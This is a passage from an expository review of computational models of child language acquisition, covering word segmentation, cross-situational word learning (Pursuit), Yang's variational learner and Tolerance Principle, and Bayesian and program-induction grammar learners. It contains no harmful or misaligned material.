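This shows that people process the two kinds of rule differently, but not why. German speakers have practiced rules that depend on phrases all their lives, and have never practiced rules that count words. The brain may also handle counting differently from tracking phrases in any domain, not only in language. Marco Tettamanti and colleagues tested this second possibility in 2009 with sequences of visual symbols. Broca's area again responded when people learned rules with flexible distances between items, but not when they learned rules with fixed distances. Its response to real grammar is therefore weak evidence for knowledge specific to language.

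In 1993, Neil Smith, Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli and Jamal Ouhalla reported a stronger effect on learning itself. They taught an invented language to a group of students and to Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages and a low non-verbal IQ. Neither Christopher nor the students worked out a rule that attached an emphatic ending to the third word of the sentence. Perhaps people don't look for counting rules when they think they are learning a language, but adults could have acquired this habit from the languages they already know.

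Infants have had much less time to acquire such expectations. Takahashi (2009), in *Beyond Statistical Learning in the Acquisition of Phrase Structure*, taught adults and infants artificial languages whose sentences had the same basic order of word types but grouped them into different phrases. In one language the first two words formed a phrase, and in the other the second and third did. Learners could find the phrases from transitional probabilities between word types. Both adults and infants extended what they had learned to new sentence structures, and only in ways that natural languages allow. A simple recurrent network, the type of neural network Elman developed, did not.

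Takahashi concludes that innate knowledge specifies the possible structures and that statistics help the learner choose among them. The infants' success makes it less likely that the bias comes from their first language, though infants old enough for such experiments have already heard a lot of speech. The network's failure shows that one type of statistical learner lacked the right bias, but it does not show that the bias must be innate or specific to language. Researchers have since trained much larger networks on impossible languages. A better test with infants would use the same phrase-like patterns in tones or shapes, to see whether infants generalise in the same way.

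## Computer models that learn from recorded speech to children

A learning method that works on an artificial language may fail on what parents actually say, because experimenters choose what the artificial language contains. Researchers test for this by running the method on CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children, and comparing its output with what a child would have to learn.

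### Finding the words

For a model that learns word boundaries, the hypothesis space contains every way of dividing an utterance into words. An utterance of *n* syllables has *n* − 1 gaps, any of which could be a boundary, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide it. For example, the three syllables of *in the park* can be divided in four ways.

In *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?* (2004), Yang tested whether a computer model could find English words using the transitional probabilities that Saffran's infants tracked. He used 226,178 words of speech to children, or 263,660 syllables, with pronunciations from a dictionary. The model received the syllables with the ends of utterances marked but no spaces between words. It put a word boundary wherever the transitional probability was lower than at the gaps on either side.

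Precision is the share of the learner's words that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct words that the learner finds. A learner that cuts *in the park* into *inthe* and *park* has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

| What the learner used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional probabilities | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Transitional probabilities and one main stress per word | 73.5% | 71.2% |
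| One main stress per word and memory for words already found | 81.5% | 90.1% |

Transitional probabilities did badly on their own because the learner puts a word boundary only where the probability is lower than at the gaps on either side. Two neighbouring gaps cannot both meet this condition. A one-syllable word in the middle of an utterance needs a boundary on each side, so the learner never finds it. This problem comes up often in speech to children, where a one-syllable word is followed by another one-syllable word 85 percent of the time. It could not arise with the three-syllable words the infants heard.

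Yang then built in the rule that each word has only one main stress. *Big bad wolf* has three stressed syllables, so it must be three words. The learner needed transitional probabilities only when unstressed syllables came between two stressed ones, to choose where to put the boundary. The last learner in the table did not use transitional probabilities. It stored the words it had found and used them to divide later utterances. Children seem to do something similar, since they make mistakes like *two dults*, from hearing *adult* as *a dult*.

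Yang concludes that statistical learning needs Universal Grammar, but the test shows only that these particular statistics are not enough on their own. The stress marks came from a dictionary, and Yang concedes that the rule would not work for small grammatical words and that researchers still have to measure how much stress information real speech contains. Children could also learn the rule. Infants use syllable statistics by seven months, earlier than they use most other clues, so they might learn how stress works from the first words they find this way.

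A learner can also fail by making a false assumption about words. *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) compared two Bayesian learners that worked from individual speech sounds. Both gave new words a low probability, especially long ones, and gave a word a higher probability the more often it had already occurred. One learner assumed that words are independent of each other, and the other assumed that each word helps predict the next.

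These models used transcripts of 9,790 utterances to children aged 13 to 23 months. *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* (2025), which reuses these transcripts, reports an average of 3.41 words per utterance and 2.87 sounds per word. A typical utterance therefore has about ten sounds with nine gaps between them, so there are 512 ways to divide it into words.

The learner that assumed independence ran common phrases together. Nearly 30 percent of the words in its version of the transcripts were sequences such as *what's that* or *do you*. The word *that* makes up 2.4 percent of all the words but 46 percent of those that follow *what's*. A learner that cannot link one word to the next can explain this only by treating *what's that* as a single word. It kept making this mistake even when Goldwater and colleagues gave it the correct vocabulary. When they shuffled the words into random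 order, which made its assumption true, its F-score rose from about 0.54 to 0.96. (The F-score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and 1 is perfect.)

The learner that allowed each word to depend on the previous one was far more accurate on the real transcripts, although its hypothesis space was larger and included every grammar the other learner considered. Restricting a hypothesis space makes learning easier only if the space still contains the right answer.

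Michael Brent had earlier written a program that assumed independence and did not have this problem. Goldwater and colleagues found that it avoided the problem only because its search missed the answer with the phrases run together, which was more probable by the program's own measure. Their own learners had to go through the transcripts thousands of times, which no child does. Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2010) later examined versions with more realistic demands.

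### Word boundaries in 31 languages

Yang suggested that transitional probabilities might be more useful in languages with longer words. Later work covers many more languages but does not settle this question. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained small language models on speech to children in 31 languages. Each model learned to predict the next speech sound from transcripts that marked the ends of utterances but not the ends of words.

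The researchers then looked for word boundaries at places where the network found the next sound hard to predict, or where it gave a high probability of the utterance ending. The probability of an ending was the better clue. This makes sense because every utterance ends at the end of a word, so a learner can use utterance endings to find word boundaries within utterances. Trained networks did better than untrained ones in all 31 languages, and training on more than about 180,000 words brought little further improvement.

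One of their methods put boundaries only at peaks in these clues, and it had the same flaw as Yang's learner. In *can I help you*, the word *I* is a single sound, so the method could not mark the start of both *I* and *help*, because two adjacent positions cannot both be peaks.

The scores cannot be compared fairly between languages. An untrained network, which places boundaries more or less at random, had an F-score of 0.55 for Cantonese and 0.20 for Quechua, because Cantonese words average 2.4 sounds and Quechua words 6.2. Goriely and Buttery also reported the best of 12 combinations of clue and method for each network, and only someone who knows the right boundaries can pick it. The results show that sound sequences contain useful information about words in every language tested, but a child would have to use it without knowing in advance which method works.

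### Pursuing one meaning at a time

Models of word meaning usually start from speech that someone has already divided into words. The hypothesis space for each word is an open list, and the learner can add any meaning that a situation suggests. A global learner, such as the eliminative one, tracks the whole list. Stevens and colleagues designed an algorithm called Pursuit, which stores much less but, unlike propose-but-verify, does not drop a good guess after one failure.

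Pursuit stores a strength, *A*(*w*, *h*), between 0 and 1 for each pairing of a word *w* and a meaning *h* that it has guessed. For a new word, it guesses the meaning in the current scene whose strongest tie to any other word is weakest, which is a soft form of mutual exclusivity. Suppose a child hears *cat* for the first time while looking at a cat and a dog. If the meaning "dog" is already paired with the word *dog* at a strength of 0.8, and "cat" is paired with no word at more than 0.6, the child guesses "cat".

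When the word comes up again, the learner retrieves only its strongest meaning and checks whether the scene contains it. If it does, the strength rises:

new *A* = *A* + γ(1 − *A*)

If it does not, the strength falls:

new *A* = *A*(1 − γ)

After a failure, the learner also picks one meaning at random from the current scene and strengthens it by the first formula. The learning rate γ is 0.02. The learner adds a word to its vocabulary when one meaning's share of the word's total strength passes a threshold. (The calculation reserves a little of the total for meanings it has not yet guessed.)

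Stevens and colleagues illustrate the differences between the methods with an invented word, *mipen*, that a learner hears in five scenes. Each scene contains three animals. An elephant appears in every scene except the fourth, and a cat appears in the first, fourth and fifth.

A global learner that counts every pairing records 15 in total, only four of them with "elephant". Suppose a learner using propose-but-verify guesses "elephant" in the first scene. It confirms the guess in the next two scenes, drops it in the fourth and picks a new meaning at random. If it picks "cat", the fifth scene confirms that guess, and the learner ends with the wrong meaning and no record of having guessed "elephant".

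Starting from the same guess, Pursuit raises the strength of "elephant" from 0.020 to 0.040 and then 0.059. In the fourth scene the strength falls only to 0.058, and "cat" enters the list at 0.020. In the fifth scene the learner still tests "elephant" first, finds it and raises its strength to 0.076. A lucky first guess helps, because a learner whose first guess is wrong has to wait until that guess fails and then pick the elephant by chance.

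### Which learner does better depends on the scenes

Stevens and colleagues tested these learners on videos of parents talking to young children and compared them with a global learner that Afsaneh Fazly and colleagues published in 2010. For each meaning in a scene, Fazly's learner divides a fixed amount of credit among the words of the utterance, in proportion to how strongly it already associates each word with that meaning. If it strongly associates *dog* with the meaning "dog", *the* gets little of the credit for that meaning when someone says *the dog*. The credit for each pairing of word and meaning adds up over many scenes.

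The Rollins videos show mothers and infants playing with toys from a box. Stevens and colleagues chose settings for each learner on 496 utterances from these videos and tested the learners again on another 184. The Cartmill collection has 560 short videos from 56 families, showing parents with children aged 14 to 18 months. The table gives the F-score of each learner's vocabulary.

| Learner | Rollins, training videos | Rollins, new videos | Cartmill videos |
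|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-but-verify | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fazly's global learner | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Pursuit | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Propose-but-verify scored so low mainly because it gives a meaning to every word, including *the* and *are*. It found 45 percent of the correct pairings in the Rollins training videos, more than either of the other models, but 96 percent of its pairings were wrong. Its F-score therefore reflects its inability to leave a word unlearned more than the value of storing one guess. The gap between Pursuit and Fazly's learner was large only on the training videos, and they were about equal on the new Rollins videos and the Cartmill videos.

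To find out what determines the models' ranking, Stevens and colleagues made artificial versions of the Cartmill data. They varied the average number of possible meanings in a scene and how often the correct meaning was among them. Each table cell gives the F-score for Pursuit, then for Fazly's learner.

| True meaning present | 3 meanings per scene | 7 meanings | 10 meanings | 15 meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
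| 100% of uses | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 |

Fazly's learner does better in clear scenes and Pursuit in confusing ones. Stevens and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Fazly's learner stores every competing meaning, and each one reduces the true meaning's share until it no longer reaches the threshold. Pursuit stores few competitors, so the true meaning stands out more. The real Cartmill videos average 7.4 meanings per scene and include the true one about 60 percent of the time, which is close to the point in the table where the two learners tie.

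The Rollins videos are an exception to this pattern. They average only 3.1 meanings per scene, and the true one is present more than 90 percent of the time, but Pursuit still did better. Stevens and colleagues suggest the reason is that the same things keep appearing together in the Rollins videos, as a family's cat and dog might, whereas the wrong meanings in the artificial scenes were drawn at random. Their explanation fits the proofs about word learning, in which the most persistent wrong meaning matters more than the number of wrong meanings.

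As in the picture experiments, people had already narrowed down the possible meanings in both collections. For the Rollins videos, someone watched each scene and listed the whole objects in view that seemed to have the participants' attention. If the list included "bird", it did not include "beak" or "animal", and it left out things that were nearly always present, such as a shoe someone was wearing. For the Cartmill videos, the possible meanings were the guesses of about 15 English-speaking adults in a muted-video experiment. These lists exclude nearly all of Quine's alternatives, so the models show how a learner could choose from a good short list, but not how a child could make one. Gabbard and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Word Learning Across Situations*, had to extend Pursuit to handle meanings that are not ready-made single objects.

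Pursuit is also too accurate to match human learners on some laboratory tasks. In a simulation of Yu and Smith's experiment with four objects in view, it was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the students and 98 percent for Fazly's learner. Propose-but-verify matched the students with four objects in view, at 54 percent, but did worse than they did with only two (76 percent against 89).

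Later models therefore add limits on memory or attention. Soh and Yang (2021), in *Memory Constraints on Cross Situational Word Learning*, allowed a learner to work on only a few words at once, moving each word to permanent storage once learned. This improved the fit to human results for both local and global learners. Pursuit had a clearer advantage in learning words with two meanings, such as *bat*. *Memory as a computational constraint in cross-situational word learning* reports that the same model can match both children and adults if the number of words it can work on changes with age. Yurovsky and Frank explain their results with a model that combines counting with limited memory and attention. Bhat, Spencer and Samuelson (2022), in *Word-Object Learning via Visual Exploration in Space (WOLVES)*, model the learner's looking as well as its memory. Once a model has such limits, it is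 harder to predict its behavior from whether it is local or global.

### Grammars in competition

Yang assumes that the parameters of Universal Grammar define a fixed set of candidate grammars. Older theories held that a child has one grammar at a time and switches to another when a sentence does not fit. Yang objects that children's speech would then change suddenly, whereas English-speaking children, for example, stop dropping subjects gradually. In Yang's variational learner, the child has all the candidate grammars at once, each with a probability.

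Yang (2018), in *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition*, gives the rule for two grammars, A with probability *p* and B with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. When the child hears a sentence, it picks one of the grammars at random according to these probabilities and tries to analyse the sentence with it. If the child picks A and the analysis succeeds, then

new *p* = *p* + γ*q*

If the analysis fails, then

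new *p* = (1 − γ)*p*

B gains whatever A loses, and the other way round. The same rule applies, with the roles reversed, if the child picks B.

The long-run result follows from the average change. Let *a* be the share of sentences that A cannot analyse and *b* the share that B cannot analyse. Adding up the four possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, gives an average change in *p* of

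γ(*bq* − *ap*)

On average, the probability *p* that the learner uses grammar A stops changing when *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the proportions of sentences on which grammars A and B fail. If everyone around the child uses A, *a* is zero and *p* rises towards 1. If the child hears a mixture of languages or dialects, and A fails on 10 percent of sentences and B on 30 percent, *p* settles around 0.75. Yang counts this lasting mixture as an advantage of the model, because adults do use competing forms, and languages change gradually while they do.

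Sentences that both grammars can analyse change *p* at random, but the changes cancel out on average. A decisive sentence, which only A can analyse, always raises *p* by γ*q*, whichever grammar the child picks, so the child's learning speed depends on how often decisive sentences occur. With a learning rate of 0.02, 35 of them cut B's probability in half. The table gives Yang's estimates of how common decisive sentences are and the average number of sentences of any kind that the child must hear to halve the rival grammar's probability.

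| What the child must learn | Decisive sentences, as a share of all sentences | Sentences needed to halve the rival | Age when children know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question words go first | 25% | 140 | Very early |
| French verbs come before adverbs | 7% | 500 | 1 year 8 months |
| English sentences need a subject | 1.2% | 2,900 | 3 years |
| The verb comes second in German and Dutch | 1.2% | 2,900 | 3 years to 3 years 2 months |
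| English does not repeat *who* inside a long question | 0.2% | 17,000 | After 4 years |

The order matches what Yang's theory predicts, but there are only five cases, and they differ in more than frequency. Long questions such as *Who do you think is in the box?* are also harder to understand and produce than short ones.

### Why English children drop subjects

The best evidence for the variational learner comes from children's errors. Until about age three, English-speaking children leave out subjects up to 30 percent of the time, as in *want cookies*. Italian speakers can leave out a subject because the verb ending shows who it is. Chinese speakers can leave out a subject or object that is already the topic of conversation.

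Most English sentences count against the Italian option because English verbs have so few endings. The learner takes longer to reject the Chinese option because Chinese speakers may also include a subject, so a sentence like *Daddy wants cookies* fits it. Sentences with a meaningless subject count against it, like *There is a toy on the floor*, where speakers include *there* only because English grammar requires a subject. These decisive sentences make up 1.2 percent of what English-speaking children hear.

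If English-speaking children sometimes use a Chinese-type grammar, they should follow its restrictions. Chinese speakers can put "tomorrow" at the front of a sentence and still leave out the subject "John" in "John believes it will rain". But they cannot do this if they have fronted the person John believes something about, as in "Bill, John believes is the teacher". The English equivalent would be that a child says *Where going?* but not *What want?*

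Yang checked this in the transcripts of a boy called Adam. Of 120 questions in which Adam left out the subject, 114 began with words like *where*, *when*, *why* or *how*. He left out the subject in only six of the 215 questions he asked about an object with *who* or *what*, about 3 percent. Yang also found, as predicted, that children who use the Chinese option part of the time leave out subjects and objects in the same proportion as Chinese children, though less often overall.

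This evidence is stronger than the link between frequency and age, because Adam had never heard Chinese. It also counts against a simpler statistical learner that only estimates how often English sentences have subjects. Nearly all of them do, so such a learner should stop dropping subjects at an early age.

The main alternative is that children know English requires a subject but find long sentences hard to produce. Pearl notes that researchers have used models to trace some other childhood errors, including certain errors in marking verbs, to immature mental abilities instead of missing knowledge. Such an account of dropped subjects would still have to explain why Adam rarely left them out in questions with *what*.

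### Problems with parameters

The variational learner needs a list of parameters, and linguists have not agreed on one. Yang acknowledges that even linguists in Chomsky's tradition are reconsidering whether parameters are a separate part of the mind's capacity for language. The learning rule works either way, because it can use any finite set of hypotheses, including ones the child has built from experience. Its success is therefore not evidence that the set is innate. The argument for innateness has to come from errors like Adam's, which follow a grammar the child has not heard.

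A large number of possible grammars does not seem to be an obstacle in itself. Yang reports that the variational learner reliably and efficiently found the right grammar in a test with 13 word-order parameters, which allow 8,192 grammars.

A more serious problem is that *a* is never zero in real speech. Parents say things like *Want some juice?*, which a grammar that requires subjects cannot analyse. If such sentences made up 0.6 percent of what a child heard and sentences with meaningless subjects 1.2 percent, *p* would settle at 1.2/(0.6 + 1.2), or two thirds, and the child would never stop dropping subjects. So the learner needs some way to discount exceptions, and in 2004 Yang listed how to handle them as an open question.

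One approach is to filter the input. Pearl's review describes recent models built on the assumption that some of the speech they learn from is misleading. These models start without information about how much is misleading or which sentences are, and infer from the data what to ignore. Models with filters have learned basic word order, among other things. The assumption that some data are unreliable is not specific to language.

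Yang's own answer is a rule for when a pattern has few enough exceptions to be worth learning. According to this Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to *N* items is productive, meaning that the learner extends it to new items, if the number of exceptions *e* satisfies

*e* ≤ *N*/ln *N*

The reason is that a rule with too many exceptions takes longer on average to use than a list. If a child does not yet know whether some of the *N* items follow the rule, those items count against it just as exceptions do.

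Yang applies this principle to the rule that English nouns can follow either *a* or *the*. Adam's mother used 914 nouns with at least one of these words, but only 277 with both. The other 637 are far more than the 134 exceptions the principle allows. But among her 50 most common nouns, 43 occurred with both, which leaves 7 exceptions, within the limit of 12. A child who knows only the common nouns can therefore learn the rule, but a child who waited to hear all 914 could not.

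The same calculation may explain how children correct a rule that is too broad without anyone telling them. Young children say *I said her no*, on the pattern of *I gave her a book*. Of the 40 most common English verbs for giving or passing something on, ten do not allow this pattern, which is within the limit of about 11 exceptions. Of the 50 most common, 16 do not, which is over the limit of 13. So the rule stops being productive as the child's vocabulary grows.

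Yang expects the principle to replace some parameters, such as whether the main word of a phrase comes first. The principle has little direct support so far. Pearl cites one experiment, in which children aged five to eight behaved as it predicts. Its predictions also depend on which items one counts, as the example of *a* and *the* shows. When Adam first said *feeled*, a sign that the *-ed* rule had become productive, he had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular, but the principle allows only 53 irregular verbs among 300. Yang attributes the difference to regular verbs that Adam knew but that do not appear in the transcripts.

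### One learning rule, two hypothesis spaces

Pursuit and the variational learner change their numbers in the same way. Since *q* is 1 − *p*, the formula for a successful grammar is new *p* = *p* + γ(1 − *p*), which is the formula for a confirmed meaning. The formulas for failure are also the same. Yang points out the connection and takes both from a rule that the psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used in the 1950s. (Pursuit always tests its strongest meaning, whereas the variational learner sometimes picks a less probable grammar.)

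With γ at 0.02, 35 confirmations raise the strength of a meaning from 0 to about 0.5. If a child needs that much evidence for each of 1,000 words, the total is 35,000 confirmations. Pursuit can accept a word sooner, but it still has to learn each word from that word's own uses. Learning one word helps with another only in that a child who has tied "elephant" to *mipen* is less likely to guess "elephant" for the next new word. By contrast, 35 decisive sentences halve the probability that subjects are optional, which affects every sentence the child will hear or say.

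The difference in listening time is smaller, because the decisive sentences, those with meaningless subjects, are rare. A child has to hear about 2,900 sentences, or roughly 10,000 words at 3.4 words per sentence, to get 35 of them. Learning 1,000 equally common words would take 35,000 words of speech if every use confirmed the right meaning. Learning 60,000 such words would take 2.1 million, so grammar has a large advantage only when the vocabulary is large.

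A failure is also more informative for the grammar learner than for the word learner, because the grammar learner has a fixed set of candidates. When one of two grammars fails, the other gains all the probability the first one loses. When "elephant" fails as the meaning of *mipen*, the word learner's list doesn't indicate what the word means instead, so it picks another meaning from the scene at random.

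The drawback is that the learner cannot find an answer outside the set. If the child's language matched neither A nor B, and A failed on 20 percent of sentences and B on 30 percent, the variational learner would settle at 60 percent A and 40 percent B and stay there however much speech it received. Pursuit, by contrast, can adopt any meaning that a scene suggests, including one that was not among its earlier hypotheses.

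## Models that choose among kinds of grammar

The researcher who lists the grammars for a variational learner has already decided what kind of grammar it will end up with. A learner could instead start with several kinds, including some unsuited to human language, and use the speech it hears to find out which kind fits best. To do that, it has to compare whole grammars that differ in length and in how many sentences they allow.

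### A list against five rules

Horning's method adds the bits needed to encode a grammar to the bits needed to encode the sentences, which accounts for both differences. Each bit saved doubles the grammar's probability.

Suppose every sentence in a small language consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. A noun phrase can take four forms, as in *she*, *dogs*, *the dog* and *the old dog*, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 types of sentence. One candidate grammar is a list of the types heard so far. The other has five rules, one for sentences and four for noun phrases. Both grammars use the same eight symbols (five word categories, "sentence", "noun phrase" and an end mark), so each symbol takes 3 bits. The five rules contain 20 symbols and take 60 bits. An entry in the list averages 6.5 symbols, or 19.5 bits.

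The rules allow 16 equally likely types, so each sentence takes 4 bits to encode. With a list of *k* types, each sentence takes log₂ *k* bits.

| Types heard, once each | List: grammar + sentences | Rules: grammar + sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 + 2 = 41 bits | 60 + 8 = 68 bits |
| 4 | 78 + 8 = 86 bits | 60 + 16 = 76 bits |
| 8 | 156 + 24 = 180 bits | 60 + 32 = 92 bits |
| 16 | 312 + 64 = 376 bits | 60 + 64 = 124 bits |

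After two types, the list is far more probable than the rules, but after four the rules are about 1,000 times as probable as the list. A learner who adopts the rules also accepts 12 types it has never heard.

Repetition can reverse this result. If the learner keeps hearing the same eight types and counts every repetition as new evidence, the list uses 3 bits per sentence instead of 4. Once each type has occurred more than 12 times, the list is ahead again.

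### Questions with two auxiliaries

*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) used this kind of comparison to re-examine a famous argument for innate grammar. English speakers turn *The boy is smiling* into *Is the boy smiling?* by moving the auxiliary verb *is* to the front. A child who has heard only simple pairs like this could infer either that the first auxiliary moves or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves.

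One rule for turning *The boy who is smiling is happy* into a question moves the first auxiliary, which wrongly gives *Is the boy who smiling is happy?* Another moves the main clause's auxiliary, which correctly gives *Is the boy who is smiling happy?* The wrong rule looks simpler because it needs only the order of the words, while the right one needs phrases inside phrases. Chomsky suggested that a person could go through life without hearing a sentence that decides between the two. Yet Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found in 1987 that children aged three to five did not make the error the wrong rule predicts. Chomsky had concluded that children start with a preference for rules about phrases. Linguists call this kind of reasoning an argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

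Both factual premises need some qualification. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that 0.045 to 0.068 percent of the sentences in two collections of speech to children were questions of the decisive kind, or roughly one in 2,000. They thought this was probably too few. Ben Ambridge and colleagues later found that children of six and seven do occasionally say things like *Can the boy who run fast can jump high?*

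Perfors and colleagues accept that something must steer children towards the right rule, but reply that children could have learned this guiding knowledge from other sentences. Few sentences give evidence about how to form a question with two auxiliaries, but every sentence gives a little evidence about whether the language is made of nested phrases.

### What one boy heard

Perfors and colleagues compared four types of grammar and gave each type the same prior probability. The first was a memorised list of sentence types, which fits the data exactly but grows with every new sentence type. The second and simplest was a one-state grammar, which let any word category follow any other. The third was regular (finite-state) grammars, and the fourth was context-free grammars, which allow nested phrases. Within each type, shorter grammars had higher priors. The researchers wrote seven grammars by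 hand, including three regular and two context-free ones, and searched by computer for improvements. They also searched by computer for regular grammars from scratch.

Perfors and colleagues used sentences that adults said to Adam, the boy whose dropped subjects Charles Yang studied, when Adam was between two and five. They replaced each word with its category, so that *Eagles can fly* became "noun, auxiliary, verb". They removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex types, which left 21,671 sentences of 2,336 sentence types. They first gave the learner only the eight types that occurred at least 500 times, then added rarer ones in stages.

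The table gives the best score they found for each type of grammar. The scores are natural logarithms without their minus signs, so lower is better, and a grammar that scores 1 lower than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

| Sentence types heard | Memorised list | Any order | Regular | Nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 116 | 130 | 118 | 159 |
| 37 | 764 | 476 | 495 | 544 |
| 67 | 1,480 | 764 | 841 | 835 |
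| 268 | 7,337 | 3,338 | 2,845 | 2,654 |
| 465 | 13,466 | 6,034 | 4,772 | 4,546 |
| 2,336 | 85,730 | 40,365 | 27,311 | 27,000 |

As in the toy example, memorising is best at first, but the nested grammars lead from 268 types onwards. On the full data, the best of them is about 10¹³⁵ times as probable as the best regular grammar. The nested grammars do better because they are shorter. To cover all 2,336 types, the hand-written nested grammars needed 69 and 120 rules, and the regular ones needed 117, 169 and 389. A regular grammar needs separate copies of its noun-phrase rules for phrases that end a sentence and phrases that don't, while a nested grammar uses the same rules for both.

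When Perfors and colleagues divided the speech by Adam's age instead, a nested grammar scored best even on one hour of conversation from when he was two years and three months old. Their learner already knew every word's category and could analyse every sentence, so they do not conclude that a two-year-old could work this out in an hour.

The nested grammars also handled the questions in the original argument. Adam heard sentences like *Eagles that are alive can fly* and *Can eagles fly?*, but no question like *Can eagles that are alive fly?* A nested grammar still allows that last question, because one rule puts an auxiliary before a noun phrase and another puts a clause inside a noun phrase. It rejects *Are eagles that alive can fly?* The best regular grammars reject both questions, and the one-state grammar accepts both.

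A general principle can be easier to learn than the particular rules that depend on it, because there are only a few types of grammar to choose from and all the data help with the choice. Similarly, Kemp and colleagues' model learned that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape before it had learned what most names meant.

The result depends on counting each sentence type once. When Perfors and colleagues counted every repetition, the best regular grammar scored far better than the best nested one, 135,704 to 145,729 (lower is better). They then tried a learner that can either build a sentence from its grammar or repeat one from memory, as people presumably do with *How's it going?* The nested grammar again scored better, 133,659 to 133,958, but they could search only some of the ways of dividing the 21,671 sentences between grammar and memory. So a child who makes this inference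 may need some tendency to discount repeated sentences. Perfors and colleagues think this tendency could come from general features of memory, and suggest testing the idea with artificial languages.

### Strings of words and their meanings

Nested grammars were among the model's options from the start, as Pearl and Sprouse point out. Perfors and colleagues concede this and say that no learner can acquire a structure it cannot represent. They claim that a child who can represent both kinds of grammar need not know in advance which kind languages use. They add that people also represent hierarchies outside language, in family trees and plans, so the ability may be domain-general.

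*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, 2011) makes a more serious objection. It argues that a child has to learn which meanings each string of words can have, and that a list of permitted strings leaves this out. *Can eagles that fly eat?* means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though that is also a sensible question. Similarly, *Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?* sounds odd because people cannot interpret *was* with *lost*, even though hikers often get lost. *Poverty of the stimulus* (2012), a post on a blog about mathematical linguistics, called the argument informal but broadly correct, and described recent Bayesian models as tied to strings.

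The grammars fitted to Adam's data do not represent such meanings. They specify which sequences of categories are allowed, and no rule in them connects a question with the corresponding statement. They also treat *can*, *do* and *is* as one category, so they cannot capture the English auxiliary system as a whole. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that any rule for forming questions will refer to phrases, so a child who has discovered phrases has taken the necessary first step.

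This is reasonable, but it solves only part of the original problem. A child who knows that sentences contain nested phrases could still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Comparing grammars explains how a child might find the structure the right rule needs, but not why the child would choose that rule for linking statements with questions.

Perfors and colleagues checked whether their grammars divided sentences into sensible phrases. A linguist analysed by hand 224 types of sentence from speech to another child, Eve. The best nested grammar matched these analyses with an F-score of 90.0, compared with 85.3 for the best regular grammar. A method that always groups words from the right scored 87.1, so sentences this simple are a weak test of structure.

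### A learner that writes programs

Another complaint was that a learner with seven grammars to choose from has more built in than a child born with one Universal Grammar. Steven Piantadosi and Yuan Yang (not Charles Yang) answered by building a learner with infinitely many hypotheses. Yuan Yang described an early version in a 2017 preprint, *One Model for the Learning of Language*, and Yang and Piantadosi (2022) presented the full version under the same title.

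In Yang and Piantadosi's model, each hypothesis is a short computer program that produces strings of symbols. The learner can build a program from any valid combination of a small set of operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first symbol of a string, flipping a weighted coin and having a program call itself. Together, these operations can express any computation. Ideal-learning theorems had already shown that a learner could in principle succeed with such a hypothesis space, but the method in those proofs cannot run on a computer. Yang and Piantadosi's learner can run on one because it samples promising programs instead of checking them all.

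One program it found writes *a*, then either adds nothing, with probability 1/3, or runs itself again, and finally writes *b*. It produces *ab* with probability 1/3, *aabb* with probability 2/9 and *aaabbb* with probability 4/27. This pattern, *n* copies of *a* followed by *n* copies of *b*, resembles sentences in which every *if* needs its own *then*. No finite-state grammar can produce it, because that would require counting an unlimited number of *a*'s.

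Yang and Piantadosi tested the learner on 74 artificial languages, giving it only positive evidence. The languages included finite-state and context-free ones, and some that no context-free grammar can describe, such as strings with equal runs of *a*, *b* and *c*. The learner learned almost all of them, often from fewer than ten strings. It had nearly mastered the *a*, *b* and *c* language after about ten strings, while a learner that memorised strings would have needed about 100,000 to do as well. It also came close to a small English-like grammar, with relations such as clauses inside clauses, after a few hundred strings of word categories.

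A few strings are enough evidence because most programs make any particular string very unlikely, so the strings rule out nearly all programs in practice. The prior then favours the shortest of those that remain.

This preference also explains how a learner could conclude from a finite sample that a language is infinite. In one test in the preprint, the language contains only the strings *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, each half as common as the one before. A program for the infinite language gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A program for the finite language multiplies each probability by 8/7, which saves about 0.19 bits per string. If the finite program is 10 bits longer, the learner needs about 52 strings before it prefers the finite language. Until then, it expects strings of unlimited length. A learner that followed the Subset Principle would choose the finite language instead.

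The preference for short programs can also lead learners to more abstract rules when their input is more varied. In 2002 Rebecca Gómez found that people notice a link between the first and last words of a three-word sequence more easily if the middle word varies more. The learner in the preprint behaved similarly. With few middle items, it preferred a list of whole strings because the list was short. The list grew with each new middle item, so with enough of them the learner preferred a program that linked the first and last items.

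### Tests on the most common strings

Kodner, Caplan and Charles Yang (2022), in *Another model not for the learning of language*, objected to the way Yang and Piantadosi measured success. For most languages, Yang and Piantadosi compared the 25 most probable strings from each program with the 25 most common strings in the training data. A program could do well on this test and still be badly wrong about all other strings. Kodner and colleagues showed that a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the previous two, also scored well on several of the languages, though linguists agree that such models are inadequate for human language. They added that Yang and Piantadosi's learner had failed to learn a 35-sentence fragment of the English auxiliary system after seven days of computing.

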